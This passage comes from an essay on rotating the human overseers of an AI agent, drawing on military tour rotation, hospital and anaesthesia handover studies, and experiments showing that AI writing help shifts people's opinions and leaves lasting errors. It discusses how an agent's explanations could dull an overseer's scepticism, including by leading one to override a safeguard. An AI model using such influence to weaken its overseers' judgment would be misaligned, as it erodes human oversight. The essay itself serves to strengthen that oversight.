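John Paul Vann, an early Army adviser in Vietnam, complained that the United States had "one year's experience twelve times over". John Sopko, then the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, repeated the remark in a speech published by his office (SIGAR, 2018). He called the yearly turnover in Afghanistan an "annual lobotomy". Sopko (2020) told Congress that most military, embassy and civilian staff left within a year, and that their successors arrived knowing little or nothing about their predecessors'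 work.

In the clearest example from SIGAR's *Staffing the Mission* (2024), new staff at the command responsible for building up the Afghan forces requested $195.2 million for specialised cargo trucks in 2013. They didn't know that their predecessors had made an identical request, which the White House and the National Security Council had already approved. Under pressure to spend quickly, they bought trucks that the Afghan government did not need. In 2016, other new staff requested ammunition that their predecessors had already judged unnecessary.

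Turnover also disrupted officials' supervision of contractors. A new supervisor could take three or four months to learn the details of one contract. The manager of one project had three supervisors in succession, each of whom wanted a different kind of monthly report. Some ran to three pages, others to 30 and some to more than 1,000. Another manager described a risk of "continual redesign". Officials with authority to sign contracts could also approve projects knowing that they would be gone before anyone saw the results, and that their replacements might have little interest in the projects.

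Handover was weak throughout. As late as 2017, the military had no standard way to ensure that people leaving had time to pass on their work. Police advisers often had little or no contact with their predecessors or successors. As a result, newcomers gave Afghan officers advice that contradicted the previous team's, which special operations advisers called "advisor fratricide".

Some departing units did offer instruction, but most incoming units preferred their own procedures, so more overlap would not have solved everything. Hospitals, which hand over patients several times a day, have done more to standardise handovers.

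### Replacing a person and replacing a unit

The argument over whether to rotate individuals or whole units goes back at least to the Korean War. General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded the forces there, opposed rotating whole units because new troops would not fight beside people who already knew the enemy, the climate and the terrain. His successor, Mark Clark, wanted to rotate whole units, but Army personnel managers decided that forming the extra units would tie up too many men.

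Individual replacement in Vietnam preserved some of what Ridgway valued. Many divisions gave new arrivals three to seven days of training in the country, and some units assigned each of them an experienced partner. But departures were not staggered at first. Harold Moore, who led a battalion there, recalled that the men who had learned to fight began going home in the summer of 1966 and took their expertise with them. Presumably many had arrived together in 1965, so their tours ended together. An organisation that appoints a whole team of overseers on the same day for one-year terms will face the same problem unless it varies the length of the first terms.

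Whole-team replacement keeps a different kind of knowledge, because members of the new unit already know each other, have trained together and can rely on one another under stress. The Army tested this more deliberately in the 1980s, when a programme called COHORT kept soldiers and their leaders in the same units for three years. At first the COHORT units in one division became effective faster than ordinary ones. After two more years, Army researchers concluded that the attempt to strengthen the division through cohesion had failed, largely because overloaded leaders had gone back to a coercive style of command. The soldiers' close bonds had also made them less tolerant of poor leaders and poor training.

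That cohesion doesn't give a unit any knowledge of the place it is sent to. Eight National Guard units took charge of training the Afghan army between 2003 and 2009, and each had to build new relationships with Afghan officers. A close-knit team also brings its own habits, which may be why so many incoming units ignored the procedures that others offered them. That independence would help a new team of AI overseers resist a predecessor's mistaken belief, but it would also make the team more likely to discard a rule that existed for a good reason.

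Nobody has compared the two methods under similar conditions. The wars, missions and armies all differed, so the contrast shows what each method tends to lose but not which loses more.

### Whether newcomers saw more clearly

The evidence from these wars gives little support to the hope that rotation brings in people who will question what their predecessors had come to accept. According to SIGAR, newcomers to Afghanistan changed a great deal, often before they understood the consequences, but were slow to doubt the mission itself. A handful of civilians had advised NATO's headquarters in Kabul for seven or eight years or longer. Jonathan Schroden, a security analyst who met them, found that they had learned how hard it was to achieve anything there and that nobody listened to them; new arrivals took their doubts for pessimism.

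One senior official described a cycle in which each unit arrived and called the task difficult, reported progress halfway through its tour, and left announcing that it had turned a corner. The next unit then called the task difficult again. This is one person's account and probably exaggerated, but it suggests how a mistaken conclusion can reappear without anyone handing it down. Each unit had about a year to show results, and Rory Stewart, a former British diplomat, told SIGAR that optimists were the ones who got promoted. Replacing the people left those incentives in place, just as rotating overseers leaves the AI system in place.

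Vietnam offers a weaker test because the change was at the top. General Creighton Abrams took over from William Westmoreland in the middle of 1968, and Hawkins (2013) found considerable continuity in how the two men thought about the war. Even one apparent change, a cut in unobserved artillery fire at places where the enemy might be, had begun under Westmoreland to save money, and Abrams continued it for the same reason. Such fire used nearly 40 per cent of the Army's artillery ammunition before 1968 and just over 29 per cent in July, Abrams's first full month.

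A fresh look may still be valuable despite these cases. The newcomers' job was to make progress, and nobody had asked them to audit their predecessors. The long-serving advisers in Kabul had also watched a project fail up close, which would make most people more sceptical. An overseer who has spent a year with a persuasive and usually correct AI agent could well become less sceptical. If a company wants its new overseers to challenge old conclusions, it should make that part of their job and protect them when they do it.

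### How much of the damage came from turnover

Official accounts of Afghanistan blame short tours for many problems, usually alongside several other causes. Brookings' *Lessons learned from the U.S. experience in Afghanistan* lists short tours with rapid expansion and pressure for quick progress. Sopko told an audience that the American approach often changed with each rotation because no lasting plan guided it (The Washington Times, 2019). With such a plan, the same turnover might have done less harm.

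Training was often poor as well. In one course for newly arrived advisers, only 5 of the 26 had attended an adviser training centre beforehand. Some soldiers assigned to mentor the Afghan police watched television dramas to learn about policing. A second year in the country would have given them more practice, but not the expertise that the Army had failed to teach, and it could not have made unrealistic goals achievable. Marc Grossman, a former US special representative for the region, noted that most staff rarely left the embassy compound, so longer tours would not have helped them to know more Afghans. Vice also quotes an earlier SIGAR report that attributes many mistakes to "willful disregard" of information that may have been available.

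The effect of turnover is easiest to separate from other causes with the trucks, since the people who placed the first order would hardly have placed it again by accident. Even in that case, a shared list of orders would have prevented the mistake without extending anyone's tour. SIGAR's recommendations include detailed exit memos for replacements, according to PubKGroup, which publishes news on government contracting.

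Turnover alone did not cause the collapse of discipline in the Army in Vietnam, though it may have made units less able to cope when other things went wrong. Some critics blamed the one-year tour for the spread of drug use, desertion and refusal of orders. Towell objects that units had rotated soldiers this way since the start of the war and had fought well until about 1968. He puts more weight on the decline in the quality of junior leaders and on the loss of purpose once the United States had decided to withdraw. The sociologist Charles Moskos thought that a fixed return date raised morale while the war seemed winnable and damaged it afterwards, when nobody wanted to be the last man killed.

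### Logs, interpreters and the length of a term

Much of what Americans lost through rotation in Afghanistan has no close equivalent in AI oversight. Advisers needed months to win the trust of Afghan officers and could not pass it on to their replacements. Daniel does not have to win the billing agent's trust. If the company keeps raw logs, he can look up what the agent did in March, whereas advisers had no such record of their predecessors' informal conversations. He should therefore need less time to learn the job, though he will still have to learn which colleagues to ask and which parts of the code worry them.

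Records help only if a successor knows to look for them. The first truck order had passed through the White House, so someone must have had a record of it. An earlier decision could be just as hard to find in a year of logs. The easiest remedy is a short register of what the previous overseer approved, refused and left unfinished. It would have little influence on the successor's judgment, because it would list the decisions without the arguments for them. The ammunition request is harder, since the newcomers needed to know their predecessors' conclusion. In such a case, Daniel could first review the request without reading Ruth's reasons, then read them before he acts.

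A successor who lacks context also depends on whoever has it. Stewart warned that a foreigner confined to a compound could end up "held prisoner by your Afghan interpreter", and SIGAR adds that some interpreters had biases and possibly motives of their own. For a new overseer, the AI agent may fill the interpreter's role, because it can explain any part of the code in seconds. Cutting Ruth's notes and briefings to protect Daniel from the agent's influence could leave him relying on the agent more than she did.

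The military figures also give a rough sense of how long an overseer's term should be, but they come mostly from recollections, and the military jobs are very different from software review.

| Post | Usual length of tour | Time needed to learn the job |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier in Vietnam | 12 months | About 2 months |
| Company commander in Vietnam | No more than 6 months | 4 to 5 months |
| Contract supervisor in Afghanistan | Under a year | 3 to 4 months for one contract |
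| Adviser to Afghan forces | A year or less | Several months to build trust |

If an overseer needs four months to learn the job, a six-month term leaves two months, or a third of the term, for fully competent work. A one-year term leaves two-thirds and a two-year term five-sixths. Doubling a very short term therefore raises this share much more than doubling a long one. An organisation that wants short terms because it fears the AI system's influence has to shorten the learning period first.

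Rotation can also keep an overseer from learning the results of her decisions, as it did with the officials who signed contracts in Afghanistan. If a change that Ruth approved in May causes a billing error the following spring, Daniel will deal with it and Ruth may never hear of it. The company can tell her about the error, wherever she now works, and ask what convinced her to approve the change.

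## Hospital handovers and the cost of lost context

Hospitals hand over patients several times a day and record what happens to them, so researchers can measure the effect of a poor handover. Nobody could say exactly how much harm poor handovers did among American units in Afghanistan, which handed over about once a year. Hospital handovers take minutes and involve no AI system, but the doctor who takes over, like Daniel, has to act on somebody else's account of a case.

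### What the night doctor needs to know

A handover transfers accountability as well as information, according to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*. A doctor who takes over for the night becomes responsible for an unusually large number of patients, most of whom she has never met, with less supervision than during the day. If one of them struggles to breathe, she relies on the day doctor's account, the medical record and what she can see at the bedside.

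The day doctor usually returns in the morning and can clear up a misunderstanding. But when a doctor finishes a rotation and moves to another ward, a successor takes over the patients for good. Ruth's departure is more like the end of a rotation. Most of the research concerns shifts and operations, so it measures what a clinician loses over hours and provides little evidence about losses over months.

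The best-known attempt to improve handovers is I-PASS, named after its five parts. The outgoing doctor starts with *illness severity*, so that the receiver knows how worried to be. The *patient summary* covers why the patient came in, what has happened since, the current assessment and the plan. The *action list* contains the jobs still to do. *Situation awareness and contingency plans* cover what might go wrong and how to respond. In *synthesis by receiver*, the incoming doctor repeats the main points so that the outgoing doctor can correct any mistakes.

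*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of a handover programme on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The programme included a two-hour workshop for residents, who are doctors still in specialist training, an hour of role play, and feedback from senior doctors who watched them hand over. At each hospital the researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then counted again in the same months of the following year. Nurses searched the records for possible errors, and two doctors classified each one without knowing which period it came from.

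| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm that could have been prevented | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from treatment without any error | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Errors of diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Errors with medication | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm by 30 per cent across 10,740 admissions. The small changes in unpreventable harm and in medication errors could easily be due to chance. A spoken handover took 2.5 minutes per patient, barely longer than the 2.4 minutes it took before.

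The study cannot prove that the handovers caused the improvement, because it had no comparison hospitals. Anything else that made the wards safer that year would have produced the same figures. Starmer and colleagues concede this, but point out that harm not caused by error stayed level. It should have fallen too if the wards had simply started treating healthier patients or recording less.

Other details are less reassuring. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether the programme had started. Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one hospital, errors fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without that hospital the overall fall is about 17 per cent instead of 23. Errors in taking histories and examining patients fell from 43 to zero, which looks more like a change in how reviewers classified errors than an effect of better conversations.

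A later project in orthopaedic surgery also improved what doctors passed on. Eight of nine handover elements were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and complications did not change significantly (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022, *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*). Structured handovers probably prevent some harm, though how much is uncertain and may depend on the ward.

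### Changing anaesthetists during an operation

Research on I-PASS compares a good handover with a poorer one. Studies of surgery can compare a handover with none, because some patients keep the same anaesthetist throughout an operation and others do not. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes*, found 14 such studies. The largest, by Jones and colleagues (2018), covered 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario. In 5,941 of these operations, the first anaesthetist handed over to another and did not return.

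Within 30 days, 44 per cent of the patients whose anaesthetist changed had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 29 per cent of the other patients. Jones and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups, including age, existing illnesses, urgency and the length of the operation, which reduced the gap from 14 percentage points to 6.8. That would still mean one additional bad outcome for every 15 handovers. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality* reports more deaths after handovers among 102,156 heart-surgery patients in the same province.

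A later randomised trial found no such harm. Meersch and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality*, assigned 1,817 patients at 12 German hospitals to have either a complete handover or none. They counted the same three kinds of bad outcome, which occurred in 30 per cent of patients with a handover and 33 per cent without. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be anywhere from 6.8 points fewer bad outcomes with a handover to 1.9 points more. The trial therefore cannot exclude a small harm, but even the top of its range is below the 4.5 to 9.1 points that Jones and colleagues estimated.

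Selection could explain much of the difference, because long operations are more dangerous and also more likely to run past the end of a shift. Suppose 9,000 operations are short and 1,000 are long, and that a quarter of the short ones and half of the long ones lead to complications, whether or not the anaesthetist changes. Anaesthetists hand over 100 of the short operations and 200 of the long ones. Of those 300 patients, 125 (42 per cent) have complications, compared with 2,625 (27 per cent) of the other 9,700. Handovers appear to add 15 percentage points of risk, even though they have no effect on complications in this example.

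Real data show the same pattern. O'Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, studied 12,111 operations at two hospitals run by Emory University. Operations in which the supervising anaesthetist changed lasted 246 minutes on average, compared with 131 minutes for the others. The odds of a complication were 1.58 times as high when the supervisor changed. Adjusting for age, sex and general health lowered this ratio only to 1.51. Adjusting also for the operation's length, its complexity and whether it began in the evening or at a weekend lowered it to 1.05, which is indistinguishable from no difference.

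But Jones and colleagues also adjusted for length and urgency, and their gap did not disappear. They could not see when in an operation the handover took place. If an operation overruns because it is going badly, and a second anaesthetist takes over because of the overrun, the records will make it look as though the handover caused the trouble. Adjusting for length can also hide real harm. If a handover slows an operation down, comparing that operation with other long ones removes part of the harm from the estimate. Random assignment avoids both problems because it settles who gets a handover before anything has gone wrong.

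The German hospitals may also have been safer places to change anaesthetists. According to a summary of a talk by the trial's lead author, published by Rethinking Clinical Trials, the trial excluded night and weekend surgery. Each supervising anaesthetist was responsible for three or four operating rooms and could have supplied context that the newcomer lacked. None of the hospitals used a standard handover protocol, but the researchers told staff what information to pass on and let them decide how. The trial is good evidence about planned daytime handovers but weaker evidence about exhausted doctors handing over emergencies at night.

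Zou and colleagues combined the studies and concluded that handovers raise the risk of death or serious complications by 44 per cent. That figure deserves little weight because it is higher than nearly all the adjusted results in their table, and 13 of the 14 studies were observational.

When a company fixes rotation dates a year ahead, trouble with the agent does not decide who gets a new overseer, so the rotation is more like the German trial than the Ontario records. But if managers move people when a project goes wrong, comparing fault rates with and without a recent change of overseer would make rotation look harmful, just as long operations made handovers look harmful. The company could avoid this by drawing rotation dates at random.

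### Diagnoses that harden and text that travels

Continuity can also do harm. Suppose a doctor in the emergency department writes that a patient with stomach pain probably has an infection. The next doctor writes "stomach infection", and a third plans treatment for it. The "probably" is gone, and three doctors now appear to agree, although only one considered other diagnoses. Doctors call this diagnostic momentum. It resembles the folder warning, which gained authority each time a member of Ruth's team approved a change with such a warning.

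The literature on handovers itself contains a small example of lost context. O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues write that, by an official estimate, 80 per cent of serious medical errors *involve* a failure of communication between caregivers. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* presents as an established finding that ineffective handovers are *responsible for* 80 per cent of serious errors. Neither paper measured the figure. A reader who sees only the second version would not learn that the figure may have started as an estimate, or that a communication failure can accompany an error without causing it.

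Electronic records make this sort of inheritance easy. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed 104 million notes about nearly two million patients at one American health system. They counted text as duplicated if a run of ten words had already appeared in the same patient's notes. By that measure, 50.1 per cent of the text was duplicated, and 45.9 per cent of the duplicated text came from a different author, so about 23 per cent of the text repeated another person's words. The duplicated share rose from 33 per cent of text written in 2015 to 54 per cent in 2020.

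The method misses paraphrases, so it probably understates the repetition, though some matches between authors may only reflect shared templates. It does not show how much of the copied text was wrong. Steinkamp and colleagues warn that a copied mistake can spread until nobody can correct it, because there are too many copies and no way to mark them all as false. An AI system that drafts notes from earlier notes could spread such mistakes faster.

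They still advise against banning copying. Some information stays true for years, and clinicians keep it in view by copying it into the latest note. Without copying, it would be scattered across many documents. At this health system, a reader had to open about 12 telephone notes to find 500 words of new text, while a single admission note held about 800. Even now, a doctor who sees ten typical patients in a day faces 691 notes, or about 85 pages.

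The case for rotation depends partly on how often newcomers catch inherited mistakes. None of the handover studies described here measured this, so they offer only indirect evidence. One study reviewed by Zou and colleagues covered 140,754 operations and found that patients whose anaesthetist took a break had about 7 per cent lower odds of serious complications or death. The temporary replacements may have noticed problems, but the original anaesthetists may also have benefited from resting, or may have taken breaks when operations were going smoothly. The German trial's slightly better results after a handover could be due to chance.

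The I-PASS results are some evidence against the idea that inherited opinions usually mislead the next doctor. Under the programme, residents passed on more of their assessments, and diagnostic errors fell by about a third. If those opinions were usually misleading, errors should have risen. However, the nurses who looked for errors worked from the records and could have missed a wrong diagnosis that every doctor had accepted, which is the kind of error that matters here. Researchers in forensic science have studied the question more directly by having a second examiner judge without knowing the first one's verdict.

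### Which parts of a handover are worth passing on

A handover contains four kinds of information. A fact is something the receiver could confirm from a record or a measurement, such as a blood pressure at noon. A pending task is a job still to do, such as chasing the result of a scan. A contingency plan is a set of steps to take if a particular thing happens. An interpretation is a judgement about what the facts mean, such as a diagnosis or the opinion that a patient is stable.

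I-PASS transmits all four. The action list contains tasks, and the contingency plans have their own part. The severity rating is an interpretation, while the patient summary mixes facts with the doctor's current assessment. The hospitals introduced all the elements at once, together with the training, so Starmer and colleagues cannot say which elements mattered most. The anaesthesia studies help even less, because most of them recorded that the staff had changed but hardly anything about what they told each other.

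Medication lists became more common in the written handovers, yet medication errors barely changed, while diagnostic errors clearly fell. This hints that lists of facts may not have produced most of the improvement. The residents could already look up a patient's drugs, but a colleague's reasoning is harder to find in a record. However, this interpretation relies heavily on error subcategories in a before-and-after study, and better facts could also have improved the diagnoses.

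Tasks are the easiest part of a handover to justify. A successor who does not know that a scan is outstanding cannot look for the result, and telling her about it need not reveal what anyone expects it to show. The duplicate truck order in Afghanistan happened because the successors did not know an equally simple fact, that their predecessors had already placed one. Passing on facts and tasks therefore has little influence on a successor's judgment, and leaving them out can do a lot of harm.

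A predecessor's interpretations are most useful when the successor has little time. A night doctor with dozens of unfamiliar patients cannot examine them all before deciding whom to visit first, so she needs the day doctor's ranking even if it is sometimes wrong. The overseer of a billing agent can usually take an hour or a day to form her own view. But an overseer who may have to stop an agent within minutes is in the night doctor's position, and withholding the predecessor's judgement from him could be dangerous.

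Nobody can completely separate facts from interpretations. A doctor convinced that her patient has a stomach infection will mention the vomiting, but may not think to mention that the pain has moved to the lower right, which would suggest appendicitis. Even if everything in her handover is true, her choice of facts would still lead the next doctor to the same diagnosis. Access to the full record partly helps because he can find what she left out, but he won't search 85 pages for it unless he suspects something is missing.

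Contingency plans can also contain an unstated judgement. A doctor who writes "If his blood pressure drops, give fluids" is assuming that the cause will be a lack of fluid, but fluids could be the wrong treatment for a patient with a failing heart. A plan is safer to inherit if it states the reason, as in "give fluids, because he has been losing blood", so that the receiver can notice when the reason no longer applies.

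Having the receiver repeat the message is useful because it shows that he heard what the other doctor meant, but it does not show that the diagnosis is correct.

### Sorting Ruth's handover to Daniel

Suppose Ruth writes half a page for Daniel before she leaves. She tells him that the agent has proposed a change to the refund code, and that someone must decide on it by Friday. Timeout and folder warnings are both harmless, she writes, and the filter hides the folder ones. If invoice totals stop matching after a release, he should undo the release and call the finance team. If a folder warning ever blocks a release, he should override it. She adds that the agent is reliable on small changes.

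It is a helpful note, and most colleagues would be glad to get it. Sorted by kind, its contents need different treatment.

| Ruth's statement | Kind | When Daniel should get it |
|---|---|---|
| The refund change needs a decision by Friday | Pending task | At once, without her opinion of the change |
| The filter hides folder warnings | Fact | At once, with a copy of the filter's settings |
| If invoice totals stop matching, undo the release and call finance | Contingency plan | At once |
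| If a folder warning blocks a release, override it | Contingency plan that assumes the warning is harmless | After he has checked the folder's permissions |
| Timeout warnings are harmless | Interpretation | At once if a record of her check exists, otherwise after he has looked into one |
| Folder warnings are harmless | Interpretation | After he has checked the folder's permissions |
| The agent is reliable on small changes | Interpretation | After he has reviewed a sample of them himself |

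The two plans look alike in writing. Undoing a release when totals don't match is a sensible precaution whatever caused the mismatch. But overriding the warning is safe only if the agent's explanation is true, and by following that instruction Daniel would remove a safeguard just when it has worked.

The two warnings are harder to deal with. Ruth investigated only the timeouts but no longer remembers which warning she checked, so if the company asked her on her last day to mark what she had verified, she might mark both. She needed to record her evidence in her first month, when she found the server's restart times. A one-line entry with a date and a link would have let Daniel confirm the explanation for the timeouts in a few minutes. The folder warning would have had an entry too, saying that the explanation came from the agent and that nobody had tested it.

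The company can hold back Ruth's judgements without losing them by putting them on a second page, which Daniel opens after filing his own findings. If a release fails on his second evening and he needs her advice, he should open the page immediately and note that he did so.

The second page should be a shared document that both of them edit, with a history of every change. Steinkamp and colleagues recommend documents like this for hospitals, to replace the separate notes that staff copy from one another. If Daniel discovers that the release process stopped resetting the folder's permissions in August, he can correct a single line, and his replacement will not find the old claim in six other notes.

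## Handover notes written by people and by AI

Ruth could ask the billing agent to draft her handover note, since it has a record of every change she approved and could write a tidy page in seconds. The company could instead require a human-only handover document, which a person writes without any AI drafting, summarising or editing. That would keep the agent's wording out of the note. How useful the rule is depends on what an AI draft would have got wrong, and on how much the agent would still influence Daniel through Ruth's beliefs.

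### AI drafts compared with doctors' notes

Doctors spend much of their day writing notes, so hospitals have a reason to try AI drafts. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), Hartman, Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to write the note that goes with a patient from the emergency department to a ward. Fixed rules copied in test results, vital signs and medications, and the model wrote the history, the possible diagnoses and the care plan. Three emergency physicians then scored the resulting notes and the notes physicians had originally written for 50 patients at a New York hospital, on a scale from 1 to 5.

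The AI notes averaged 4.06 for safety and had an error rate of 9.6 per cent, compared with 4.50 and 2.0 per cent for the physicians' notes. The reviewers thought that the few invented facts posed little or no risk, and they were more worried about gaps and faulty reasoning. They gave the second-worst safety score to the AI's omissions in 8.7 per cent of their ratings and to its reasoning in 7.3 per cent. They never gave a physician's note that score for either problem.

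The safety scores are for notes used without correction. The reviewers had helped to build the system, which makes their preference for the physicians' notes more convincing. But the AI notes scored higher, 0.69 to 0.46, on an automatic measure of how closely each note agreed with the patient's records. A physician may write down things she saw or heard that nobody had recorded, and such a measure could count them as errors. A company that graded handover notes by software might therefore prefer AI drafts just because they match the existing records more closely.

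More recently, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap. In April 2025, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital without knowing which ones a physician had written. The AI summaries were less complete, more concise and about equally correct, and both kinds had a median total score of 14 out of 15. But both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5 per cent of cases and the AI's in only 85.3 per cent. Medians can be equal even when a minority of the notes are poor, which matters to Daniel because he gets only one handover note.

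Studies disagree about omissions. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, GPT-4 summarised simulated records from general practice and left out important information less often than clinicians did, although its overall rating was slightly lower (7.00 out of 10, against 7.39). Studies may disagree because an invented patient's file contains everything worth knowing, whereas a doctor who has met a real patient may know things that the file lacks. Similarly, the billing agent's logs would contain every change it made in a year, but not Ruth's unease about parts of the code.

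### Drafts that a person corrects

Doctors who edit an AI draft may produce better notes than doctors or AI models working alone. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared 300 notes that doctors wrote without AI, 300 AI drafts and 300 notes that doctors wrote with AI help, all based on the same 50 cases. The notes written with AI help were more complete, correct, concise and useful than those written without it, and the median writing time fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.

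*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital. Seventeen physicians wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for each of six simulated eye patients. Eight edited AI drafts, and nine wrote from scratch. Specialists scored the physicians' documents and the unedited AI drafts out of 10.

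| Document | Physician alone | AI alone | AI draft edited by a physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

In the main analysis, the only statistically significant improvement over physicians working alone was in referral letters. Editing a summary took about a minute less than writing one from scratch, and editing a referral letter took almost a minute more, but neither difference was statistically significant. Only one specialist rated each case, and the physicians' own department had helped to develop the tool. The raters correctly identified 76 per cent of the summaries that physicians had written alone, so they were not fully blind to the source.

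Still, the two studies suggest that a ban on AI drafting would make some routine documents worse. The errors in unedited drafts are a poor justification for the ban, since newer models will probably make fewer of them.

A better reason is that the AI models in these hospitals had not treated the patients. The billing agent would summarise its own work, including the decisions Daniel has to judge. If it explained the folder permissions to Ruth incorrectly, its draft would probably repeat the mistake, and her editing would be the only check. The physicians in Kyoto could correct a draft because they had the patient's record and no reason to accept the AI's version. Ruth already believes the agent's explanation, so she would leave the mistake in.

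Saving time also matters less for a rotation than for a hospital shift. A doctor may write many notes in a day, but Ruth writes one handover a year. Spending four hours on it without AI help would take about a quarter of one per cent of her working year. The bigger problem with a ban is that she would have to search a year of logs herself or rely on her memory. She would probably forget things that the agent could list at once.

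### How AI help changes the writer's opinion

Writing with an AI model can change what the writer thinks. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded". The team found a similar effect on a second topic.

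Two later experiments, with 2,582 participants in all, confirmed the result. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) gave people biased autocomplete suggestions as they wrote about subjects such as the death penalty, and their attitudes moved towards the AI's position. A Particle.news summary, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. That is an eighth of the scale, roughly the same proportion as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with AI persuaders, although the topics and methods differed.

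Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that suggestions also had a stronger effect than ready-made arguments that people only read. This would mean that Ruth risks more by writing the note with the agent than by reading the agent's own summary. The researchers' explanation is that people come to believe what they have written themselves. This can't be the whole explanation, because Particle.news reports that attitudes shifted even among people who did not accept the suggested text.

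*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with an opinionated assistant stop searching their memory for ideas and instead evaluate and develop the ones on the screen. If Ruth began with a blank page, she might remember that the agent once changed the refund code in a way she never understood. If she began with the agent's draft, she would check whether each sentence looked right, and nothing in the draft would remind her of what it left out.

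These participants were writing about public issues and may have had no firm opinions on them, whereas Ruth knows her subject. She has also talked to the agent every working day for a year, so an afternoon of co-writing may add little to what she already accepts from it. The human-only rule probably does more to protect the opinions she formed independently of the agent, which an AI draft could crowd out.

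### How the wording changes the reader's opinion

AI help also distorts how readers see writers and their opinions, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). The paper reports five studies by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Bocconi University. In these studies, 2,939 writers in Britain gave their political opinions and worked with AI-assisted versions of their text, and 19,889 readers rated the paragraphs. In a handover, AI help could make Ruth's hesitant remark about the agent read as a firm endorsement.

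A slanted description can also change a reader's judgement. In the third experiment of *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, about 190 people chose personality traits for male and female characters, first alone and then with short descriptions written by GPT-3.5. Descriptions that fitted gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, and descriptions that went against the stereotypes reversed the bias. The effect was large, but the characters were invented, so no choice of traits was correct and readers had little basis for keeping to their original judgements.

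Experts with more at stake also respond to wording. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites research in which physicians were more likely to choose surgery when its results were presented as survival rates than as equivalent death rates.

An AI summary could mislead Daniel in the same way without saying anything false. "No release has failed because of a folder warning" and "nobody has checked the folder's permissions this year" could both be true, but only the second would lead him to check them. Under a human-only rule, Ruth would choose between those sentences instead of the agent. She believes the warning is harmless, so she would probably write the first.

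### Errors that outlast the AI's help

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people go on making an AI system's mistakes after it has stopped advising them. Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples and decided whether each came from a patient with an invented disease, based only on whether it had more dark cells or more light ones. For some participants, a label above each image gave what they took to be an AI system's verdict. In the first two experiments, the label was right for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for the other ten, which were the only ones with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light.

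In the second experiment, which had 199 participants, people with AI help misclassified 35 per cent of those images, compared with 6 per cent for people working alone. Everyone then classified 25 more images without help. Those who had seen the AI's labels still misclassified 18 per cent of the critical images, compared with 5 per cent for the others. They also leaned towards the AI's mistake on images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled.

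The third experiment, with 197 participants, produced a stronger result. The same researchers repeated the test in 2026 with 243 people. The table shows how often people misclassified the images that the AI got wrong. The last column is for people who had received no AI help up to that point.

| Experiment | With AI help | After the help ended | No AI help so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% |
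| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% | 6% |
| 2026, third experiment, after a warning about AI errors | 32% | 15% | 6% |

Noticing the mistakes was not enough to prevent this. In the third experiment of 2023, 81 per cent of participants said they had detected errors in the AI's advice. Individual results varied widely, which suggests that some people copied the mistake on most images while many others never did. An organisation therefore can't assume that an overseer has escaped the influence just because her colleagues have.

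Vicente and Matute describe the effect as long term, but the unaided stage came straight after the aided one, and participants in the later online experiments finished the whole task in about 14 minutes. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect on opinions had gone within months, which is a reason to doubt that errors from such a short exposure would last. A year of daily exposure could have a more durable effect. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found in several kinds of task that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. Vicente and Matute also cite a case study of clinicians whose decisions changed after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. The researchers who ran it believe that the clinicians had intuitively worked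 out the model's criteria and adopted them.

### Who wrote the note and where its beliefs came from

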